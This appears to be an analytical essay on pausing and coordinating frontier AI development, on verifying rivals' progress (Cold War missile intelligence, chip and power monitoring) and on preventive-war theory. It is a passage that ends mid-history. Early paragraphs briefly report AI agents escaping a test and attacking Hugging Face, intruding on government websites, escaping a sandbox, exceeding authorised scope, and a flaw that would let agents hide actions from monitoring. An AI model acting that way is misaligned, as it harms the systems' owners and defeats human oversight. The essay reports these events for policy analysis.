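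AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, are a closer counterpart to the generals and the submarine crew. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. UA.News, citing Euronews, reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also intruded on American and Australian government websites. A government that found a foreign company's agent in its networks could make the same mistake as Kennedy's advisers and assume that somebody had ordered the attack.

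Companies are still learning to supervise these agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this. The companies, which a president might be unable to direct, therefore can't fully direct their own systems.

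### What companies stopped in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic publicly promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It then rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company with that policy pauses only when it has little to lose by pausing. Breaking the old promise wasn't ruinous, since investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion nine months later.

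In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, a more modest request than a pause.

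Several pauses followed anyway. The first, at OpenAI, came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Anthropic announced its own restrictions on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI stopped training again in September and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

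| Company and period | What stopped | For how long | Reason | What rivals released around then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Security, after the attack on Hugging Face | Meta's Muse Glimmer; xAI's Grok 4.6 |
| Anthropic, summer | External hacking evaluations and some riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Security and alignment, after its models broke into three organisations' systems during tests | Muse Glimmer; Grok 4.6 |
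| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5; Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access |
| OpenAI, from late September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended when reported | In tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Several Gemini 4 models; Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
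| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks | Better alignment and protection against theft | Google's Gemini 4 Neon |

The November dates for Google's models come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay.

Each of these companies paused because it was worried about its own models or security, not as a concession to a rival, and none made its pause conditional on a competitor doing the same. A safety pause ends when the company is satisfied with its repairs, while a concession can be withdrawn if the other side cheats. A safety pause can even strengthen the company that pauses. Anthropic used its delay partly to protect its model's weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and Beijing is unlikely to see better protection against theft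 as a concession.

Anthropic's November delay comes closest to voluntary restraint. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no safety or security incident caused the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

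According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), smaller research projects continued during the delay. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. Those transfers may set it back more than the later start date, since the people who move stop working on making models more capable.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives Anthropic little credit for the delay, because the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already listed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors, and new products kept arriving on schedule. By this account, Anthropic gave up more earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. But holding back a release is a weaker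 form of restraint than not training the model, because the developer can still use it internally.

### Calls to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that the industry should improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordinating companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the outside evaluators.

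Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised outside evaluators similar access at OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

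Altman's promise is the clearest case in 2026 of one company matching another's step. It resembles the small reciprocal payments in Schelling's charity example, though the two companies offered access to inspectors and neither slowed down.

Others saw no need for a joint slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied this three days after the essay and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. His argument favours letting each company decide for itself when to slow down. That works if the main danger comes from a company's own mistakes, but it doesn't relieve the pressure to keep up that the July signatories described. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also disagreed with Amodei, and UA.News notes that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his chips.

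By 30 November Amodei had concluded that voluntary steps weren't enough. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it to help build more capable ones, and Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company that finished four such models a year would spend 56 days waiting under Anthropic's rule and 240 to 360 days under the proposed law. Its researchers could keep using older models during each wait, so AI would still help build better AI, but more slowly.

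On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before each increase. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI also wants common standards, so that companies aren't at a disadvantage for taking longer over safety, and that its September pause hurt its competitive position. Altman and Brockman, unlike Amodei, didn't say what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

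Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example, which works best if it leads the field, but he admits that a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy draws rivals into the race to superintelligence along with the race to be safe. That does more harm than good if even the best company's precautions are inadequate, as he believes they are.

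### Whether governments can take the wheel

Competing companies can't easily agree to slow down together, because a court might treat the agreement as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Amodei also thinks that some of the most useful forms of coordination will need government support.

The American government's main response so far has been a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and a board committee reviews the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no agency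 supervises it.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. These measures could make a reckless company easier to spot, but none of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI.

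Washington has stronger tools. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies and will probably compel executives to testify. A federal task force is considering how to use existing liability laws against them. Vonk's *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (2026) mentions in passing that the government had Anthropic's Fable 5 model pulled in June. If so, officials have already shown they can take a model off the market, though that is easier than stopping a training run inside a company's data centre.

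The bigger obstacle is that the president doesn't want to slow down. An order in June set up only a voluntary review of new models before release. Ferguson traces its weakness to opposition from Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and to Trump's own fear of losing the lead over China. Ya Libnan notes that there was still no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Kennedy held back military chiefs who wanted to strike in 1962, whereas in 2026 the president refused to impose limits that several company heads were asking for.

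The companies also help shape what the government wants. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim (April 2026) call technology actors "power brokers" in the title of *When the chips are down*, a paper that Rendall and colleagues cite. Money is one source of this power. Ferguson reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that Brockman supports, raised more than $125 million in a year and argues that AI rules would help China gain superiority. Brockman himself now also argues for limits on superintelligence. A president who asked the industry for advice on slowing down would hear both arguments.

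Sacks sees the calls for regulation as another use of that power. He accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", in which large firms shape rules that only they can afford to follow. UA.News cites a reply from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who says that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas this argument is taking place in public before a wary electorate. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, but he would let a regulator set the threshold. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if that threshold were low enough to cover small developers.

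China's government has a firmer hold on its companies. In November 2020 its regulators blocked the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before it was due. The listing would have been the largest in history. The Communist Party has committees inside many private firms, and AI developers must register public chatbots with the authorities. If Beijing ordered Alibaba or Tencent to halt a training run, they would probably obey.

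Beijing has power over China's AI companies but doesn't direct everything they do. The companies compete hard with one another, and the government wants them to succeed. It also couldn't recall models that developers such as DeepSeek have already published for anyone to download. Still, in talks on a joint halt, Xi could make a promise on behalf of China's largest companies, while an American president would first need a law or the companies' agreement. Beijing's power over its companies would also make it harder to disown one that broke the deal.

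Chinese officials used to this kind of authority may find it hard to believe that an American company speaks only for itself. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which called the September essay an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. Amodei's plan for slowing down gave this accusation some grounds because it also kept the restrictions on selling chips to China.

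## Whether rivals can see each other's progress

A company or government that slows down gets no credit for it if its rival can't see the change. American intelligence agencies took nearly four years to find out how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, but in October 1962 they identified the missile sites in Cuba about a day after the decisive reconnaissance flight. How quickly rivals can detect a change in AI development depends on which parts of the work leave traces that an outsider can find.

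### The photographs of October 1962

Until that flight, the evidence about Cuba was poor. Exiles in Miami had been passing on rumours of nuclear missiles since 1960, but the agencies couldn't confirm them. Most analysts thought the Soviet build-up of 1962 was defensive. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, was almost alone in expecting nuclear missiles. In September the administration restricted flights by U-2 spy planes over Cuba, because China had just shot one down and Moscow had protested about another over Sakhalin. The first medium-range missiles reached the port of Mariel on 15 September, but no aircraft photographed their launch sites for another month.

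A U-2 flew over western Cuba on 14 October, and by the next evening analysts had found three launch sites near San Cristóbal. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the United States and Britain, had already explained how long such missiles took to become operational. This persuaded Kennedy that he had a little time for diplomacy.

The photographs proved that the launch sites existed, but they didn't reveal the nuclear warheads. According to the National Security Archive's *CIA map, “Reconnaissance Objectives in Cuba”* (2022), Soviet warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them. Nearly a hundred were for short-range tactical weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* adds that Kennedy's advisers hadn't imagined such weapons might be in Cuba, and that Soviet commanders on the island could have fired them without codes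 from Moscow. Fidel Castro refused to admit UN inspectors, so the Americans checked the Soviet withdrawal from the air and sea. They lifted the quarantine on 20 November with the tactical weapons still in place. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned of them at a conference in Havana in 1992.

### The missile gap

The missile gap was the mistaken belief, in the late 1950s, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, compares US intelligence agencies' forecasts of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

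| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast of deployed Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Analysts had watched the Soviet Union repeatedly test its first ICBM, the SS-6. They judged the missile itself fairly well but assumed the Soviet Union would deploy it widely. The SS-6 was cumbersome, and its fuel couldn't be stored in it for long. The analysts missed that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better model.

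US intelligence agencies also disagreed about what the lack of evidence meant. In 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a large deployment would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have left signs. The Air Force replied that the spies and spy planes were missing the evidence. As late as June 1961, the joint estimate left open whether the Soviet Union had deployed few missiles or had hidden them well. The Army and Navy thought the Soviets had "a few" launchers, while the Air Force thought they had at least 120. Parkinson and Potter observe that the 36 dissenting footnotes to the 1960 estimate suited the services' short-term interests.

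Several sources together corrected the US estimate of Soviet missiles. The Corona satellite programme returned its first usable photographs in August 1960, and by the following summer its images showed ICBM sites under construction. A launch-pad explosion led analysts to a new missile, the SS-7, and Penkovsky reported that the missile gap was a hoax. On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, in the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They also forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, a range that included the eventual 91. The Air Force disagreed and put the mid-1961 total at about 50.

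The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) partly blames the supposed gap on public comparisons of what the Soviet Union might build with what the United States planned to build. Comparisons of American and Chinese AI have the same weakness when they compare one side's announced plans with a guess about the other's. A large data centre is about as easy to photograph as a launch site, but its owner's plans for it are as hard to detect as the Soviet decision to stop at four SS-6 launchers.

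### Arnold's four problems

Deterrence by sabotage, as in the MAIM proposal, works only if each government knows when the other is close to a breakthrough. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither could count on knowing this.

Governments can measure chips, computing power and data centres, but these are weak proxies for AI progress. New algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning from less data may matter as much, and all can fit in a researcher's notebook. A government that relied on counting hardware might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or miss a new architecture that needed no extra chips.

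AI may also advance in sudden spurts. If a breakthrough gave a laboratory a decisive lead within days, the lead might become permanent while its rival was still checking the first reports. Arnold thinks a frightened government might then prefer to attack on incomplete information, and that its rival might attack first because it expected this.

Development is dispersed as well. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites. He thinks Chinese spies have an advantage because security at Western laboratories is poor and China's government can watch its own people far more closely. American analysts can partly make up for this by studying the models that Chinese companies publish.

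Finally, spying can itself provoke the rival, because files copied to find out how far a project has got can also be used to catch up. In 1960 the United States sent a U-2 to photograph suspected Soviet missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, hoping to settle the argument over the missile gap. The Soviet Union shot it down on 1 May, before it reached them. The incident wrecked a summit in Paris that month and ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, leaving the Americans with less information than before.

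Arnold adds that a state might spread false information to look less advanced than it is. Khrushchev instead exaggerated his missile force, because a large one would deter an attack. A state that expected sabotage would have reason to hide its best work until rivals could no longer stop it. An observer who had learned from the missile gap to discount boasts would be looking for exaggeration when the state was hiding its progress.

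Hendrycks and Khoja give Arnold the same reply they give their other critics, that these dangers would exist without MAIM. That is a fair defence against the charge that their proposal creates the danger, but it doesn't show that the proposal would work, since a threat tied to a rival's progress requires better information than a general policy of keeping up does.

### The surprise of DeepSeek's R1

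Arnold's main example of a surprise is R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, a loss of nearly $600 billion in market value. He cites a report in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations had said they were surprised. The publication inferred that American intelligence had not given adequate warning.

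Much of the shock was about money. Arnold writes that R1 cost considerably less than American frontier models. The widely reported figure of $5.6 million came from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1. The company multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and said the total left out earlier research and experiments. In a *Nature* paper in September 2025, it put the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000. Neither figure includes the purchase of the hardware. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. That is an outsider's estimate, but it covers buying servers, while the $5.6 million covers only the computing time used to train V3, so both could be roughly right.

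Most of the warning signs were public. DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 in November 2024, two months before the full model. In December it published V3, with a detailed account of how it had made training cheaper. A summer 2024 paper from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had described a cluster of about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that V3 was the real innovation, that it roughly followed the existing trend of falling costs, and that people should have noticed it a month earlier. He runs a competitor and was arguing for chip export controls, but the release dates support his point about timing.

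R1 is weaker evidence of hidden progress than Arnold suggests, because it mainly surprised people who had not been following what DeepSeek published. A better-staffed intelligence office could have avoided that surprise. R1 does support his point about proxies. An analyst who ranked laboratories by their spending on a single training run would have underrated DeepSeek, and one who then mistook $5.6 million for the full cost would have concluded that anybody could do the same. A state secretly seeking dominance would presumably not post a preview, as DeepSeek did.

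### How much an alarm is worth

Even a good warning system will produce mostly false alarms if the event it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a breakout under way in 2 per cent of quarters. The watching state detects 80 per cent of breakouts and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of ordinary quarters. Over 1,000 quarters, it could expect 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones.

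| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout under way | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No breakout | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms are real, so the probability of a breakout after an alarm is about 14 per cent. The alarm is still informative, since the probability beforehand was 2 per cent. But a minister who heard that the system caught 80 per cent of breakouts might easily assume that an alarm is 80 per cent likely to be real.

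A long race makes false alarms hard to avoid. If a state's monitoring had a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm each quarter, the chance of at least one in five years without a breakout would be 88 per cent (1 − 0.9^20). Dispersed development has a similar effect. A state that watched twelve laboratories separately, each with the same false-alarm rate, would get at least one false alarm in 72 per cent of quarters.

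Independent confirmation helps a great deal. A second alarm of the same quality, from an unrelated source, would raise the probability of a breakout from 14 to 57 per cent, and a third would raise it to 91. Two agencies that have heard the same rumour count as only one alarm. The Americans had several independent sources, including satellites, missile tests and a spy, when they found that the supposed missile gap did not exist, but it took them more than a year to put the evidence together.

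### What outsiders can measure

Chips are the easiest part of an AI programme to count, because so few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It had located the buildings for only 15 per cent, though it was looking only for large, visible sites. It attributed 1.12 million of the 4.5 million chips it couldn't trace to a company to China. The rest belong to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners.

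Satellites can find large data centres more easily than small ones, but they can't show what the chips inside are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection is reliable above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Analysts recognise data centres above that size mainly by their cooling equipment. Power lines also help. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, compares them with the lines that serve aluminium smelters, which ordinary commercial satellites can see.

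Public models reveal more about ability. Anyone can test them, and outsiders can also study the internal workings of open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes for download. Several leading Chinese companies publish such models, which gives American analysts a view of Chinese work that they never had of Soviet missiles. But a company chooses what to publish and when. While Anthropic held back Mythos, an observer who relied on general releases was up to four months out of date. Safeguards also hide ability. A foreign tester couldn't use the restricted public version of GPT-6 Astra to measure the hacking skill that OpenAI rated Critical.

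Even a tester with full access may lack tasks hard enough to measure the best models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR put an early version of Mythos at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June it described its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. METR could tell that the best models had exceeded the range it could measure reliably, but not by how much, which a rival worried about a breakout would need to know.

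The remaining gaps are in work that stays inside the company. Outsiders can't test a model that its developer uses only internally, read an algorithm that its researchers haven't published, or easily tell how much of the company's research is automated.

### Whether verification could help

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think visibility is probably high now because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they expect this could change. They also point out that any standoff based on sabotage would require security at AI projects to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments watch and interfere. For example, when Anthropic improves its protection against theft, it may make the world safer from criminals but also make it harder for the Chinese government to see the company's progress.

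Agreed inspections could let rivals see each other's progress without exposing their work to theft. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must check that each side's declared computing is what that side claims, and that nobody has large amounts of undeclared computing. The paper describes six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. States could start on the last three with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined cheat could get round the technical layers until engineers improve them substantially.

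*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a way to detect training runs hidden in a data centre that is supposed only to run finished models for customers. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls with each round of calculation, and a meter outside the chips can detect this pattern. The detector caught most disguised runs within a day, using a statistical test that inspectors can check as often as they like without accumulating false alarms. The most effective disguise still went undetected after a day in about one run in seven, but it needed 93 per cent more computing to produce an equally good model.

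The meter has to be at the site, however, so the method requires the owner's cooperation. It is also designed to detect training, but an intelligence recursion would include a great deal of work by AI agents that write code and plan experiments. That work uses power in a way closer to serving customers, so inspectors might catch the training of the successor model and miss the automated research that led to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges this kind of compromise. It targets large training runs because researchers don't yet understand the dangers well enough to define dangerous development directly.

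*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. It would record the traffic for later checks that both sides could trust, but so far it is only a schematic design. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for measures that governments could introduce in about a year to check whether exported chips are still where they should be, who is using them and for what. The same checks could later support an international agreement.

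Hidden sites are the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that states could track new chips through the few factories that make them, and could shut down any monitored site that broke the rules. Finding chips that are already hidden gets harder as a dangerous project needs fewer of them. Suppose a project needs 100 megawatts today and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. In a little over two years it would drop below 10 megawatts, the level at which satellites can no longer detect sites reliably. A register of chips would be most useful if governments started it now, while a forbidden project would still be easy to spot.

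These proposals address Arnold's point about dispersed sites better than his point about sudden advances. An inspector with time and permission can count the chips in twelve buildings, but a meter would not detect a new algorithm that made the same chips several times more productive.

### Whether uncertainty restrains rivals or drives them

Uncertainty held Kennedy back in October 1962. The Air Force couldn't promise that a strike would destroy every missile in Cuba, and the Soviets might have fired a surviving one at an American city. The Soviet tactical nuclear weapons on the island were a better reason for caution, but they didn't restrain him because nobody in Washington suspected they were there. Leaders can be careful about gaps in their knowledge when they're aware of them, but the ExComm discussed an invasion without allowing for nuclear attacks on the landing force.

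Over the longer Cold War, uncertainty mostly sped up the arms race. Before the missile gap, the United States feared a bomber gap. In 1956 a U-2 photographed one Soviet airbase, and analysts estimated the size of the Soviet fleet by multiplying up from the aircraft there, not knowing that the whole fleet was at that base. The US Air Force expanded in response until it had more than 2,500 bombers. The United States also later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although it had known since September 1961 that the Soviet missile lead was imaginary.

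The difference lies partly in how much harm a mistake does. With the illustrative alarm above, a response is worthwhile on average only if its benefit in a real breakout is at least six times the loss it causes in a false one (98 / 16). An attack on a nuclear-armed state rarely meets that test, because a mistaken attack could be ruinous. Buying more chips meets it easily, since the worst result is an underused data centre whose spare capacity may still be sold. Uncertainty about AI should therefore encourage spending and, most of the time, discourage sabotage. But a government that believes a missed breakout would mean its own destruction could decide to attack on an alarm it knew was probably false.

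Better information would remove some of this pressure, but it can also provoke the weaker side. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy defence secretary, ended Khrushchev's bluff by announcing that American nuclear forces were far stronger than the Soviet Union's. McCone came to believe that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba to make up for American superiority, and many historians count that among Khrushchev's motives. Tan's model of the AI race contains the same danger, because the lagging side starts to sprint once it learns that its rival is almost ready to deploy.

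## Two slow rivalries and how they ended

A government that sees itself falling behind can race harder, as the lagging side does in Tan's model, or attack while it still has a good chance of winning. The possibility of such an attack is the main theoretical reason to expect a slow race to end in a sudden crisis. Two long rivalries offer a test of that expectation. Britain and Germany competed to build battleships from 1898 to about 1912, and the United States and Israel spent more than twenty years trying to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon.

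### Why a declining state might attack

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is normally some settlement that both would prefer. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they may fail to reach one even if each knows the other's strength and motives. A rising state can promise not to increase its demands, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it has the advantage. The declining state may therefore fight now, even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

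The speed of the change matters as much as its size. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. Suppose a dispute is worth 1 a year, a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that value, and governments discount the future by 5 per cent a year. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning today, so attacking would bring it an average of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year. If its chance will drop to 30 per cent next year, the rising state will then insist on at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which leaves 0.44. Even if the declining state could keep the whole prize this year, waiting would be worth only 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.44 = 0.468, so it does better to attack.

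If the same 30 points disappeared in ten yearly steps, waiting could be worth as much as 0.66. The rising state could then keep the peace by leaving almost everything to its rival in the early years, since it would still gain more by growing than by fighting immediately.

For very patient governments, the one-step shift needed to cause a war is d / (1 − d), where d is the share of the value that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the value, the shift needed is 25 percentage points. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, however fast the rival grows. The theory therefore predicts preventive attacks mainly when the attacker expects to escape most of the damage, and that is hard to expect in a war between nuclear powers.

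A long race can also lead to war without any sudden shift. Powell describes a state that must keep paying for the forces that deter its rival. If arming indefinitely would cost more than the expected cost of a war to remove the threat, the state may choose war.

Secrecy adds another danger. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment rather than economic growth. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace holds. If they can't, the state may be tempted to build a weapon in secret and reveal it once it is finished. Rivals who know this may attack without conclusive evidence. Their example is Iraq, which the United States invaded in 2003 over weapons programmes that had ended years before.

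An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and predicts a significant risk of war before one state develops it. Whether Powell's condition would hold depends on the likelihood and speed of intelligence recursion, which are disputed. If AI improves smoothly, the shift in power in any single year may be too small, but a recursion that turned a six-month lead into military dominance could cause a large enough shift.

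### Arms races and war in the statistics

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between major powers to see how often arms races lead to war. He multiplied the two sides' rates of military growth before each dispute, so that the result would be high only if both were arming fast. By this measure, 28 disputes followed an arms race, and 23 of them became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

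Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised how Wallace coded his cases and found a much weaker link between arms races and escalation when he tried to repeat the work. A very fast build-up by one state could produce a high score on Wallace's index even if its rival was hardly arming. Wallace had also split the two world wars into many pairs of enemies and counted each pair as a separate war. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes and found a positive link every time, though a far smaller one than Wallace's.

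| | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, one of several tests | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

In Sample's test, 14 of the 53 disputes became wars. About 6 would have if arms races made no difference, and chance would produce a gap that large about 3 times in 10,000. The gap in Diehl's smaller sample could easily be luck, since it would arise by chance about 3 times in 10. War was more common after a race in both samples, so neither result supports the maxim that states keep the peace by preparing for war.

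Sample also found that many disputes Wallace and Diehl had counted as arms races without a war were between states that fought each other within five years. Two rivals can evidently get through one crisis and go to war in the next.

All these counts begin with a dispute, so they leave out any race that never produced one. If twenty races led to five disputes and one war, the table would show a war rate of one in five instead of one in twenty. The figures can therefore help us judge whether a race makes a crisis more dangerous, but not whether it makes a crisis more likely.

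They also do not establish what causes what. States arm because they expect to fight, and a border dispute can cause both the race and the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* adds that territorial disputes escalate much more often than others, and that the link between build-ups and escalation disappears for major powers after the Second World War. That period is the most relevant to the United States and China, but major powers have fought each other so rarely since 1945 that there is little for a statistical test to detect.

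### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany began the naval race in 1898, when its parliament, the Reichstag, passed a law for a fleet of 19 battleships. In 1900 it doubled the target to 38. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy office, wanted a fleet so strong that Britain would make concessions rather than risk its naval supremacy by fighting it. He didn't expect the fleet to match the Royal Navy.

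Tirpitz knew that Germany would first have to pass through a "danger zone", in which its fleet was big enough to alarm Britain but too small to be safe. The British navy had attacked Copenhagen in 1807 and seized the Danish fleet to keep it from Napoleon. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy from 1904, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain do something similar to the German fleet. The king reportedly told Fisher he must be mad. Britain also had a safer option than war, because it could build ships faster than Germany.

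In 1906 the Royal Navy under Fisher completed HMS *Dreadnought*. With ten heavy guns and turbine engines, it outclassed every other battleship afloat. It also made Britain's many older battleships much less valuable, which reduced the lead Germany had to overcome. In 1908 Germany amended its naval law to raise its building rate to four big ships a year until 1911.

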